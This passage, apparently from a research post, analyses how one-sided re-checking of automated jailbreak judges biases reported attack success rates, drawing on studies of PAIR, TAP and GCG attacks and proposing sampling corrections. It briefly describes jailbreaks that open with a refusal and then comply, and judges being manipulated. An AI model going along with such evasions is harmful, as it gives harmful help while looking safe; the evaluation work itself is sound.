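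Missed successes lower the rate further, though by less than in the single-attempt case, because the search continues after a miss and may succeed again. If the judge caught only 65% of true successes and raised no false alarms, the confirmed rate per goal would be 48%. The earlier formula for single attempts doesn't work for goals, since multiplying 64% by 0.65 would give 42%. If the judge also has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the confirmed rate falls to 32%, half the true rate of 64%.

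Franco's PAIR campaigns allowed up to 12 rounds in each of 8 parallel streams. Against Opus 4.8, the confirmed success rate was 7.7%. If one in ten of the roughly 1,800 rejected attempts would have succeeded with its remaining tries, the rate would have been nearly 12%. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, since Franco's data can't show what those tries would have produced.

Early stopping can also make later rounds look less useful than they are. Franco found that successful jailbreaks came mostly in the first few rounds and inferred that further rounds help the attacker little. But in the 20-attempt example, where every attempt is equally likely to work, confirmed successes would be 14% as common on the last attempt as on the first, because most searches would already have ended. Early stopping could explain part of the pattern for PAIR against Opus 4.8, where the scorer flagged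 about half of all attempts, but it explains much less for TAP against Fable 5, where the scorer flagged about 8%.

One solution is to re-check each flag while the attack is running and resume the search if the flag is false. In the example, this recovers the full 64%. It takes about 1,280 re-checks per 1,000 goals, compared with 880 when the attack stops at the first flag. Another solution is to run all 20 attempts and re-check every flag, which takes about 2,000 re-checks.

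Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If half of all flags are genuine and the judge's errors are independent, one flag gives a 50% chance of at least one real success, and three give an 87.5% chance. In practice, a judge may repeat the same mistake on one request, so extra flags could raise the chance by less than this.

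Beyer and colleagues found evidence that taking more responses per request makes the success rate less sensitive to false alarms. They tested GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a request, on the small model Gemma 3 1B. Correcting for false alarms lowered the success rate from 73% to 70% with 50 responses per request, and from 25% to 20% with one. The size of the second correction is doubtful, because multiplying 25% by the 59% precision they report would give 15%. But a larger correction to the single-response rate would strengthen their finding.

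### The sign of the bias in each design

The per-attempt rates below come from the 1,000-response example and the per-goal rates from the 20-attempt example. Both sets are based on a perfect re-check. The third row covers studies that leave unflagged responses out of the denominator and so report precision as if it were a success rate.

| Design | Measured rate | True rate | Direction of the bias |
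|---|---|---|---|
| No re-check | 11.0% of attempts | 10% | Upward if false alarms outnumber misses, downward if misses outnumber false alarms |
| Re-check flagged responses only, or multiply the raw rate by precision | 6.5% of attempts | 10% | Downward, unless the judge misses nothing |
| Re-check flagged responses only, and divide by the number re-checked | 59.1% of flagged responses | 10% | Upward for any judge that does better than chance |
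| Re-check unflagged responses only | 14.5% of attempts | 10% | Upward, unless the judge raises no false alarms |
| Re-check every response | 10.0% of attempts | 10% | None |
| Stop at the first flag, no re-check | 88% of goals | 64% | Upward here, but downward if the judge misses enough successes |
| Stop at the first flag, then re-check it | 44% of goals | 64% | Downward, even if the judge misses nothing |
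| Resume the attack after each rejected flag | 64% of goals | 64% | None here, but downward if the judge misses successes |

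## How often automated judges miss real jailbreaks

The size of the bias depends on the first judge's sensitivity, the share of successful jailbreaks it catches. Sensitivity can be calculated from published data for dozens of combinations of judge and test set, and it ranges from about 1% to 97%. Small, cheap judges have the lowest sensitivities. Larger judges mostly miss 5% to 25% of successful jailbreaks in test data, and they may miss more in ordinary use.

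### Four judges on the same 596 responses

Gao used the responses that HarmBench's developers had collected to validate their classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao treated the majority verdict as correct. The judges were the HarmBench classifier and three small chat models, which Gao asked whether the response complied with the harmful request. With 270 true successes, or 45.3% of the responses, the published precision and recall give these counts:

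| Judge | Flagged | False alarms | Successes missed | Sensitivity | Raw rate | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 315 | 52 | 7 | 97.4% | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 41 | 95 | 64.8% | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 3 | 223 | 17.4% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 2 | 254 | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The last column is what a perfect re-check of the flagged responses would leave.

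A one-sided re-check would make the two Qwen models look like excellent judges. A team using Qwen2.5-7B would re-check 50 responses, uphold 47 and conclude that its judge was right 94% of the time. It would then report a success rate of 7.9%, about a sixth of the true rate, because the re-check would not find the 223 successes the judge had missed.

Gao's figures probably exaggerate the gap between the classifier and the chat models. The classifier had an advantage because its developers had assembled the responses. The chat models were small, and Gao didn't tune their prompt, acknowledging that the prompt's wording may explain some of the low recall. Gao also shows that people can manipulate judges, so recall measured on ordinary responses may not hold for responses written to mislead the judge.

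### Why a crude first judge can work better

Gao's chat models date from 2024, but some newer small models do even worse. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) tested three of them on human-labelled HarmBench responses. Their data contain 270 successes and 326 failures, the same counts as Gao's, so the responses are almost certainly the same. When asked simply whether the response complied with the request, Qwen 3.5 9B identified about 4 of the 270 successes, Ministral 3 8B identified about 9, and Gemma 4 12B identified 158.

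They compared this plain question with three other methods: StrongREJECT's rubric, a keyword rule that checks only how the response begins, and their own semantic reconstruction game. In the game, a model is given only the response and infers what request it would answer. The model then compares this reconstruction with five decoys, which are similar requests for something slightly different. The response counts as a success if the reconstruction matches the original request better than most of the decoys do.

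For each method, the table gives the results with whichever of the three models caught the most successes. The true rate is again 45.3%, and the confirmed rates assume a perfect re-check.

| Method | Model | Sensitivity | Raw rate | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yes-or-no question | Gemma 4 12B | 58.5% | 36.4% | 26.5% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | Qwen 3.5 9B | 22.6% | 13.9% | 10.2% |
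| Reconstruction game | Gemma 4 12B | 71.1% | 36.1% | 32.2% |
| Keyword rule | None | 90.0% | 64.6% | 40.8% |

The keyword rule raises 142 false alarms, and its raw rate is 19 points too high. But a re-check removes the false alarms, and the resulting rate is closer to the true rate than any of the language-model judges could get. The same happened on a second set of 1,361 responses, of which 21.4% were successes. The keyword rule flagged 73% of them, and a perfect re-check would have lowered the rate to 20.4%. With the best version of the reconstruction game as the first judge, the re-checked rate would have been 15.0%.

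Davis and colleagues designed their game to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some jailbreaks, because they think reported success rates are generally too high. That trade-off makes sense if the judge's verdict is final, but it is the wrong one for the first stage of a one-sided re-check.

Using the keyword rule on the second set would mean re-checking 994 responses instead of about 300. If the re-check wrongly upheld one in ten of the 716 false alarms, those errors would add about 5 percentage points to the measured rate. The rule also misses any response that opens with a refusal and then complies. About a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks that Franco read opened roughly this way, so the rule might miss more successes against recent Anthropic models than it did here.

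Many of the successes that the small judges missed were partial. Davis and colleagues also used responses from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, including 34 incomplete answers that human labelers counted as fulfilling the request. With the StrongREJECT rubric, Gemma 4 12B flagged only one or two of them, and only about six of the 34 fuller answers. The rubric gives a score between 0 and 1, and part of the problem may be that the researchers chose to count only scores above 0.5 as successes.

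### Larger judges

Mu's comparison of six judging systems gives much better results. All the systems that needed a chat model used the same one, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model modified to rarely refuse. Mu discusses accuracy and false alarms more than missed successes, but the misses can be calculated. For example, on a set of 330 responses with 73 successes, JailbreakBench's judge had an accuracy of 85.5%, or 48 errors, and a precision of 64.7%. Together, these figures imply that it caught 55 successes, missed 18 and raised 30 false alarms.

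| Judge | Test set | True successes | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | JailMeter-Eva | 73 | 6 | 92% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | JailMeter-Eva | 73 | 8 | 89% |
| JailbreakBench | JailMeter-Eva | 73 | 18 | 75% |
| JADES | JailbreakQR | about 211 | about 20 | about 90% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | JailbreakQR | about 211 | about 26 | about 88% |
| HarmBench classifier | JailbreakQR | about 211 | about 30 | about 86% |

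JADES, the best of these systems, splits the request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one. Its developers also created JailbreakQR, which might have given it an advantage on that set, but it did just as well on the other one.

The StrongREJECT rubric had a sensitivity of 88% or 89% in Mu's tests and between 13% and 25% in those of Davis and colleagues. The chat model, the cut-off score and the responses all differed, so we can't tell which mattered most. But researchers can't take a sensitivity figure from another study just because they use the same rubric. Gao and Mu both tested the same HarmBench classifier, except that Gao compressed it to save memory. It missed 3% of the successes in one set of tests and about 14% in the other.

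Mu chose a modified model so that the judge wouldn't refuse to process harmful text. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, raises the related concern that safety training may make a judge score responses conservatively and so undercount jailbreaks. This could explain some of the very low figures for ordinary chat models, but neither researcher tested it by comparing a judge with and without safety training.

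FAR.AI found that a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks, which is the most direct measurement for a judge that uses a recent commercial model. Timm and colleagues found that the share missed ranged from 11% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology. A study relying on this judge would therefore miss about three times as large a share of successes in biology as in cyberattacks.

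At first, people marked 74 responses as successes that the judge had not flagged. The team then reviewed its disagreements with the judge and reclassified 16 of these as failures, which lowered the miss rate and left 58 misses. The team did not recheck responses that both the judge and a person had marked as failures, so the true number of misses could be higher.

The 23.6% also depends on how the team chose the responses. All 246 successes came from two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The team's balanced sample for this pair had 194 flagged and 206 unflagged responses, and 58 of the unflagged ones were successes, a false omission rate of 28%. In ordinary testing, most responses may be unflagged, and at the same false omission rate, a larger share of successes would then go unflagged.

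Suppose the judge flagged 200 of 1,000 attempts, with the same precision and false omission rate. About 194 of the flagged responses would be real jailbreaks, but so would about 225 of the 800 unflagged ones. The judge's sensitivity would be only 46%, and re-checking only the flagged responses would give a success rate of 19% when the true rate was 42%. These figures are illustrative, since the sample's mix of subjects and models may not match an ordinary run.

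The same judge missed no successes in the team's random sample of 200 attempts on two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It left 198 of the attempts unflagged, and after the review none of the 200 counted as a success, so the judge's sensitivity can't be calculated. The false omission rate was zero for these two models, 20% for Gemini and 36% for Grok, so a figure measured on one target model can be badly wrong for another.

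### What the "coin flip" result covers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges on responses that were unusually hard to judge, and found that on these responses the judges performed on average only slightly better than chance.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four open models, ranging from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen 3 32B, on 100 HarmBench requests, using direct requests and four automated attacks. A version of StrongREJECT trained for scoring picked out the responses that looked harmful, and people then rated each of these from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Responses rated 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. The raters judged whether the model was complying, so instructions that wouldn't work in practice could still count.

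They labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people through a labelling company for the other 4,272. In a spot check of 90 of the hired workers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts. In total, people rated 1,437 responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round. By the counts, 22% were harmful.)

The researchers then tested four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, against these labels. For their main comparison, they selected 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, so that guessing would be 50% accurate. The judges averaged about 57%. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for those from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for those from Gemma 27B.

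Changing the judges' cut-off scores would not have helped much, as their AUROCs show. AUROC is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. For one judge, JailJudge, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 on Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the attack.

The researchers attribute these results to shifts in the data: attacks distort the responses, each model writes differently, and some kinds of harm are harder to recognise. Those explanations are plausible, but the way the researchers selected responses would lower accuracy even without these shifts. They removed every response that StrongREJECT did not flag, including the plain refusals that judges usually classify correctly, so the only harmless responses left were ones this automated judge had wrongly flagged.

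StrongREJECT had flagged every response in the balanced set, so it would score exactly 50% there, however accurate it was on the full set of attempts. Any judge that tends to make the same mistakes will also score close to 50%. The HarmBench classifier's 90% accuracy in Gao's tests is therefore compatible with a near-chance result here. The figures from *A Coin Flip for Safety* are most relevant to someone who wants to re-check StrongREJECT's flags with one of these judges, since they come from the same kind of response.

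The labels also can't show how many successes StrongREJECT missed. It caught all 1,437 successes in this dataset, so a naive calculation would put its sensitivity at 100%, as in the prostate example. The other four judges' sensitivity is uncertain too, because the data show only how often they catch successes that StrongREJECT also caught. If judges tend to overlook the same responses, these four would catch a smaller share of the successes that StrongREJECT missed.

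### When judges disagree about fixed responses

Some studies give the same stored responses to several judges. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) did this with Garak, an open-source tool that sends large batches of attacks to a model and scores the replies. Most of Garak's built-in judges are keyword or pattern rules. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack against three models and had Grok 4.1 also judge all of the roughly 23,000 responses.

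The built-in judges and Grok 4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. A third judge, GPT-5.2, then re-scored every response in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. If GPT-5.2's verdicts are taken as correct, the built-in judges were right 72% of the time and Grok 4.1 was right 89% of the time. In the malware category, the built-in judge was right only 21% of the time.

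Because GPT-5.2 re-scored both flagged and unflagged responses, this design can detect missed successes. However, the 72% and 89% figures combine misses with false alarms, so they don't show which error was more common.

Erez and colleagues report misses and false alarms separately for GPT-5.2 itself. One of them labelled 200 responses by hand and found that GPT-5.2 had missed 4 successful jailbreaks and raised 10 false alarms. The reported agreement of 93% and kappa of 0.85 imply that the sample contained either about 71 or about 123 true successes. Sensitivity was therefore roughly 94% to 97%, which is high, though it rests on one person's labels. Three of the four misses were in the category on controversial topics.

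In other cases, judges differ on what should count as success. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used four judges from several companies to re-score stored responses from its tests of defences. On attacks written as programming tasks, all four judges gave the same setting the lower success rate, but their rates differed by a factor of two to four. They differed mostly on responses that contained the outline of a working attack program without the harmful part.

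Zhang and colleagues say that whether such a response counts as a success depends on the judge, and they treat their absolute rates as specific to the judge. A study that defined success precisely could settle many of these cases. Without such a definition, we can't tell whether the strictest judge missed successes or the most lenient one counted failures as successes.

The final attack success rate can't exceed the first judge's raw rate, because a one-sided re-check can't add successes that the first judge missed. If the strictest of four judges goes first and flags a quarter as many responses as the most lenient, the final rate can be at most a quarter of the lenient judge's raw rate, even if the lenient judge does the re-check.

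Even a single judge can give the same response different verdicts. For one model, Zhang and colleagues happened to have two word-for-word identical sets of 100 responses, which the judge had scored separately. The two verdicts differed on 7 of the 100 responses for one attack and 3 for another.

### Why agreement doesn't give the sensitivity

Papers that compare a judge with human labels often report only the agreement rate or Cohen's kappa. Both measures combine missed jailbreaks with false alarms, but the bias from a one-sided re-check depends only on the misses.

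Suppose two judges label the same 1,000 responses, half of which are true successes. The first misses 100 successes and raises no false alarms, while the second misses none and raises 100 false alarms. Each agrees with the correct labels 90% of the time and has a kappa of 0.80. But the first has a sensitivity of 80% and the second 100%, so a perfect re-check of the flagged responses would give a success rate of 40% with the first judge and the correct 50% with the second.

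Real judges with similar overall agreement can differ almost as much in the share of successes they miss. FAR.AI's judge agreed with people on 89.0% of responses, and the HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90.1% in Gao's tests. Their kappas, calculated from the counts, are about 0.77 and 0.80. Yet FAR.AI's judge missed nearly a quarter of the successes, while the HarmBench classifier missed less than 3%.

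Agreement is even less informative when attacks rarely work. If 5% of attempts succeed, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the correct labels 95% of the time. Kappa would be zero for that judge, which reveals the problem, but for a judge that flags some responses, kappa doesn't show which errors are misses and which are false alarms. Gao's worst judge was 57.1% accurate, only slightly better than the 54.7% it would have scored by flagging nothing.

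A judge's agreement with people does limit the bias. Every missed success is a disagreement, so if a judge agrees with people on 89% of a sample and the re-check is perfect, the confirmed rate for that sample is at most 11 percentage points too low. For FAR.AI's sample it was 9.7 points too low, close to the limit. But an 11-point limit doesn't help for a model whose true rate is 5%, because the confirmed rate can't be more than 5 points too low anyway.

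A judge's errors can also change direction within one study. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) tested jailbreaks that use images. A person labelled 250 responses from four versions of the experiment and agreed with the automated judge on 80% of them (kappa 0.59). The researchers had deliberately included many borderline cases, so they weighted the labels to estimate how the success rate would change if a person judged every response. It would rise by 7.2 percentage points in one version, which means that misses outnumbered false alarms there, and fall by 3.4 points in another. The version with the 7.2-point error also had the highest kappa, 0.68.

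## Choosing which unflagged responses to re-check, and how many

A judge's sensitivity varies so much between test sets that researchers have to check some of their own unflagged responses to find out how many jailbreaks the judge missed. A random sample is enough to estimate the number of misses or put a limit on it.

Lawyers use the same method, called elusion testing, when software helps decide which documents one side in a lawsuit must hand over. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute in which an agreed order required the plaintiff to review a random sample of the documents it had discarded. The share of discarded documents that are relevant is the false omission rate.

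### Preparing and reading the sample

The team should write down what counts as a success before anyone reads an unflagged response. Many of these responses are borderline, such as an outline of an attack program that leaves out the harmful part. Deciding these cases during the review can make the judge look more or less accurate than it is.

The next step is to set aside empty replies, which can't contain a jailbreak. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Fable 5 gave empty replies to 44% of the TAP and PAP attempts, so a random sample of 100 of its unflagged attempts would include about 46 with no text to read.

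Empty replies stay in the denominator as failures if the study counts all attempts, but the false omission rate then applies only to the rest. Fable 5 had about 14,900 unflagged attempts, of which about 8,100 had text. If 1% of a sample with text turned out to be successes, that would imply about 81 misses. Applying the 1% to all 14,900 would give 149. (Replies that are blank because the software crashed belong in the separate "unscoreable" count.)

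The team then uses a computer to draw a random sample from the remaining unflagged responses. It should sample individual responses rather than every response to a few requests, because responses to the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so ten of them provide less information than ten responses to different requests. If the study reports the share of goals with at least one successful jailbreak, the team should instead sample from the goals with no confirmed success and check every response to each sampled goal. Finding a missed jailbreak on a goal that already has a confirmed success wouldn't change the rate.

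To hide the first verdict from reviewers, the team can shuffle the flagged responses and the sampled unflagged ones into one queue and leave out the judge's scores and explanations. In the 1,000-response example, 110 flagged responses and a sample of 100 unflagged ones would make a queue of 210. A single queue also means the same people apply the same standard to both kinds. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, similarly recommends that legal teams sample the documents people have already reviewed as well as the discarded ones, because checking only the discarded set can overestimate recall.

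Reviewers also need to see whole responses, because some jailbreaks open with a refusal. In one that Franco read, the model refused to help with emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". In another, the model said the prompt seemed to be cut off, then gave all seven steps of the deception the prompt had been leading up to.

Finally, the team should record each response's chance of selection. In a simple random sample of 100 from 890, every response has the same 11.2% chance, so each sampled response stands for 8.9 responses. The record is essential if the team samples some responses more heavily than others.

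### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the team checks 100 of the 890 unflagged responses and finds no successes. The other 790 could still include some, and a formula called the rule of three gives an upper limit on how many.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had seen no complications from a procedure. If an event hasn't occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

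The rule follows from the chance of finding nothing. If a share p of the unflagged responses are successes, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

With 100 clean checks, the limit is 3%, or about 27 of the 890 responses. Adding these to the 65 confirmed successes gives 92, so the true rate lies between 6.5% and about 9.2%. The rule slightly overestimates the limit here because the team has read a good part of the pool. An exact calculation gives a limit of 24 misses instead of 27.

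In the original example, 35 of the 890 unflagged responses were successes. A random sample of 100 would most likely contain about four, which would give a much less precise result. Four successes in 100 checks are compatible with a false omission rate from about 1% to 10%, or 10 to 88 misses, and so with a true attack success rate between 7.5% and 15.3%. Checking 400 responses instead would cut this range by at least half.

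*Defense-as-Skill* audited two judges, one that had helped build the test cases and one that scored the final experiments. The audits upheld 88% of the first judge's successes and 96% of the second's. They covered 31.7% and 18.0% of the cases, which is consistent with samples of 100 each, half of them apparent failures. Neither audit found a successful attack that the judge had missed, but the researchers warned that some might still exist. The rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound on how common they are.

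If so, the limit for each judge is 3/50, or 6%. With the new defence in place, one set of attacks had a measured success rate of 10.4%. If 6% of the apparent failures were really successes, the true rate would be about 5 percentage points higher.

### Why low success rates need so many checks

A limit of 3% is useful when the confirmed rate is 6.5%, but nearly useless when that rate is far below 1%. Franco tried six fixed disguises, such as Base64 encoding and role-play, on Fable 5, and the panel confirmed 17 successes in 46,956 attempts, or 0.04%. Nearly all the other attempts were unflagged, so a false omission rate of 0.1% would mean about 47 more successes and a true rate almost four times the confirmed one.

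The table gives the rule-of-three limits for this campaign, assuming that every check comes back clean:

| Clean checks | Highest false omission rate | Highest number of misses | Highest true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 1,400 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | about 470 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 140 | 0.34% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 47 | 0.14% |

So it takes about 3,000 checks with no misses to rule out a false omission rate of 0.1%. A sample that size will probably contain no misses only if the true rate is much lower than 0.1%. At 0.1%, a team would find three misses on average, and at 0.01% it would still have about a one-in-four chance of finding at least one.

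At two minutes each, 3,000 checks would take one person 100 hours. Franco's five-model panel would have to give 15,000 verdicts, less than half the number it gave on the flagged attempts. That seems feasible, although a panel that wrongly judged one in 1,000 failed attempts successful would add about three misses that weren't real.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty in tests of code written by language models, where some failure rates were only a few in 100,000. Its method used 1,024 labelled outputs for each estimate. Direct random sampling with the same number of labels would have found no failures for most of the test targets.

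### Estimates that rest on a handful of misses

When re-checking finds only one or two misses, the corrected estimate is hardly more reliable than when it finds none. Cronin and Vickers show this in their imaging example by varying the number of cancers found among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans. The scan's corrected sensitivity is 57% with the original five cancers, 77% with two, 87% with one, and 100% with none. One patient's result can therefore move the estimate by ten percentage points or more in a study of 500 people.

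Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published research. A study of a self-administered test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a sensitivity of 100% after correcting for verification bias, because no patient with a negative test had turned out to have the disease. They calculate that if one had, the sensitivity would have fallen to 70%.

To measure how unstable such corrections are, they simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. The test's AUROC was 0.75. About 10% of the people got a definitive diagnosis, and the share ranged from 0.6% in the lowest tenth of test scores to 34% in the highest. In five repetitions on the same people, the corrected AUROC ranged from 0.550, barely better than guessing, to 0.852.

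Over 2,000 repetitions, the corrected values were right on average but varied so much that the study was only about as precise as one that diagnosed everyone in a sample of 100 people. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. These intervals came from bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. If the data contain no misses, neither will the resamples, so the method can't account for the possibility of misses.

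Spreading checks across the range of scores can matter more than doing more of them. When Cronin and Vickers diagnosed 10% of people (about 500), spread fairly evenly across the range, the intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. When they diagnosed 60% (about 3,000), mostly people with high scores and almost nobody in the lowest 30% of scores, the intervals contained it only 67% of the time.

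They suggest that researchers who expect verification bias plan a random sample of people who test negative, large enough to contain an adequate number of false negatives.

### Checking near-threshold responses more heavily

Researchers can often find more misses with the same number of checks by dividing the unflagged responses into groups by judge score, called strata, and sampling each group separately. Many judges score each response and flag it if the score passes a threshold, so a response just below the threshold is more likely to be a missed success than one with a score of zero.

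Suppose 90 of the 890 unflagged responses in the example scored just below the threshold, and 30% of those are successes, compared with 1% of the other 800. That makes 27 + 8 = 35 misses, as before. A team that samples in proportion to group size would use 10 of its 100 checks on the near-threshold group and 90 on the rest.

The best split under these assumptions is the Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It gives each group a number of checks proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its verdicts. For yes-or-no verdicts with a share p of successes, this is

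checks in a group ∝ group size × √(p × (1 − p))

The near-threshold group has a weight of 90 × 0.458 ≈ 41, and the other group has a weight of 800 × 0.0995 ≈ 80. Scaling these weights to a total of 100 checks gives 34 near the threshold and 66 elsewhere. The group with more varied verdicts gets more checks relative to its size, because a few checks are enough to learn about a group whose members are nearly all alike.

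The next table compares ways of allocating the 100 checks. The last column is the standard error of the estimated number of misses. The true number of misses is 35.

| Design | Checks near the threshold | Checks elsewhere | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 10 | about 90 | 16.3 |
| Proportional to group size | 10 | 90 | 14.7 |
| Neyman allocation | 34 | 66 | 10.9 |
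| Too heavily near the threshold | 80 | 20 | 17.7 |

A simple random sample would need about 195 checks to match the Neyman allocation. But a team that trusted the judge's low scores too much and checked only 20 of the 800 would do worse than if it had ignored the scores.

When the team samples the two groups at different rates, it needs to weight the results. Under the Neyman allocation, each response checked near the threshold represents 90/34, or about 2.6, unflagged responses, and each one checked elsewhere represents 800/66, or about 12. If the team finds ten successes near the threshold and one elsewhere, it estimates 26.5 + 12.1, or about 39, misses. If it instead treated these as 11 successes in a simple random sample of 100, it would estimate 98.

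Grouping responses by something other than score can also be useful. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that stratified sampling saves the most human reviews when the judge predicts people's ratings well in some groups and badly in others. FAR.AI's judge missed a much larger share of jailbreaks in biology than in cyberattacks, so a team using it might also divide responses by subject.

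### How far to trust the judge's scores

The Neyman allocation depends on how often successes occur in each group, which nobody knows before checking. Researchers have to guess from the judge's scores, and Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, show that guessing this way can go badly wrong. They took data that people had fully labelled, revealed some of the labels, and measured how close various methods came to the result from all the labels.

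Grouping responses by score and sampling each group in proportion to its size reliably helped. On three sets of human preference data, sampling without score groups gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher. Using the judge's confidence to give some groups more labels and others fewer was much riskier. Across 19 question-answering systems, it reduced the mean squared error for 13, but the change ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

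In the worst case, the judge scored the answers in its top group as almost certainly correct, so the method cut that group from 25 labels to five, although people rejected 23% of the group's answers. A jailbreak judge that gives near-zero scores to responses that open with a refusal and then comply would cause the same kind of error, because the audit would re-check very few of those responses.

The recommended starting point is proportional sampling within score groups. The groups shouldn't be too small. In one test with 100 labels, dividing the data into 40 groups left 30 of them with only two labels each, and using half as many score bins worked better.

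Other methods limit the damage by guaranteeing some checks in every group. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller model to predict which questions will be hard for a larger one. It adds 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5, so no group's sampling rate can fall much below 60% of another's. With 70 labels, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with simple random sampling, and on average it needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision. Those tests used questions with known answers, so the savings may differ when people have to judge whether a response is harmful.

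Pinterest uses a similar safeguard to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that samples high-risk items more heavily but adds a small constant to every risk score, so that every item has some chance of selection. The system never uses the score as a label, and it weights each item by the inverse of its selection probability. If the risk scores get worse, the weights keep the estimate unbiased, but the confidence interval usually widens.

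Very unequal weights are a warning sign, because one success with a large weight can dominate the result. Dobi and colleagues monitor how uneven the weights are with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example above, it is about 80 for the Neyman allocation and only 25 for the design with 80 checks near the threshold. It doesn't measure precision, since the Neyman allocation is more precise than 100 equally weighted checks, which have an effective sample size of 100.

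A team can also start with a pilot sample and use its results to allocate the remaining checks. Lee and colleagues do this to estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity. They label about ten true successes and ten true failures, measure the judge's error rate on each, and calculate how many more of each to label. In simulations with 200 labels, this gave shorter confidence intervals than an even split. Researchers auditing jailbreaks can't apply this method directly, because they don't know which responses are true successes until someone has read them. They can only choose which responses to check by the first judge's verdict or score.

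Pilots also have statistical drawbacks. When Liu, Zou and colleagues used a cautious version of pilot-based allocation, it beat allocation by the judge's scores alone for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems but in only one of eight tests on preference data. For the question-answering systems, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. The pilot labels had helped decide which items were labeled later and were also used in the final estimate, which can bias it. A team can avoid this bias by using the pilot only to plan the audit and basing the estimate on a fresh sample, if it can collect the extra labels.

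## Correcting the rate when both sides were sampled

A team that has re-checked its flagged responses and a random sample of the unflagged ones can estimate the true rate with one line of arithmetic. Begg and Greenes published the method in the journal *Biometrics* in 1983 to correct the measured accuracy of diagnostic tests when only some patients had received a definitive diagnosis.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

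The correction estimates the labels that nobody collected. As de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011), it assumes that disease is as common among unchecked patients with a positive test as among checked ones, and does the same for patients with a negative test. The result is a full table, as if everyone had been checked. For an attack success rate, only the total number of successes matters, so the calculation reduces to

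corrected rate = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × false omission rate

The first term is the confirmed rate, which is also what Gao's precision correction gives. The second term adds the estimated share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged.

In the 1,000-response example, the judge flagged 110 responses and the re-check upheld 65. Suppose the team also checks 100 of the 890 unflagged responses, chosen at random, and finds 4 successes:

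0.110 × 0.591 + 0.890 × 0.04 = 0.065 + 0.0356 = 0.1006

The corrected rate is about 10.1%, compared with a confirmed rate of 6.5% and a true rate of 10%. It is this close to the true rate partly by luck. Each success in the sample represents 8.9 responses, so finding three would have given 9.2% and finding five about 11%.

The team checked every flag, so all the uncertainty about these 1,000 responses comes from the 4 successes in 100 checks. The exact 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate is therefore still 7.5% to 15.3%. The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 6.6% to 13.5%, which understates how high the rate could be. An interval for the rate across all the attempts this attack might produce, not just these 1,000, should be slightly wider.

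The formula also works when the team has checked only a random sample of the flags. In the imaging example from Cronin and Vickers, a fifth of the 500 patients had abnormal scans. Biopsies found disease in two-thirds of the checked patients with abnormal scans and an eighth of the checked patients with normal scans. The corrected prevalence is 0.2 × 0.667 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 23%. Dividing the 50 confirmed cases with abnormal scans by all 500 patients would give 10%, and counting only patients who had biopsies would give 48%.

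### What the same counts imply about the judge

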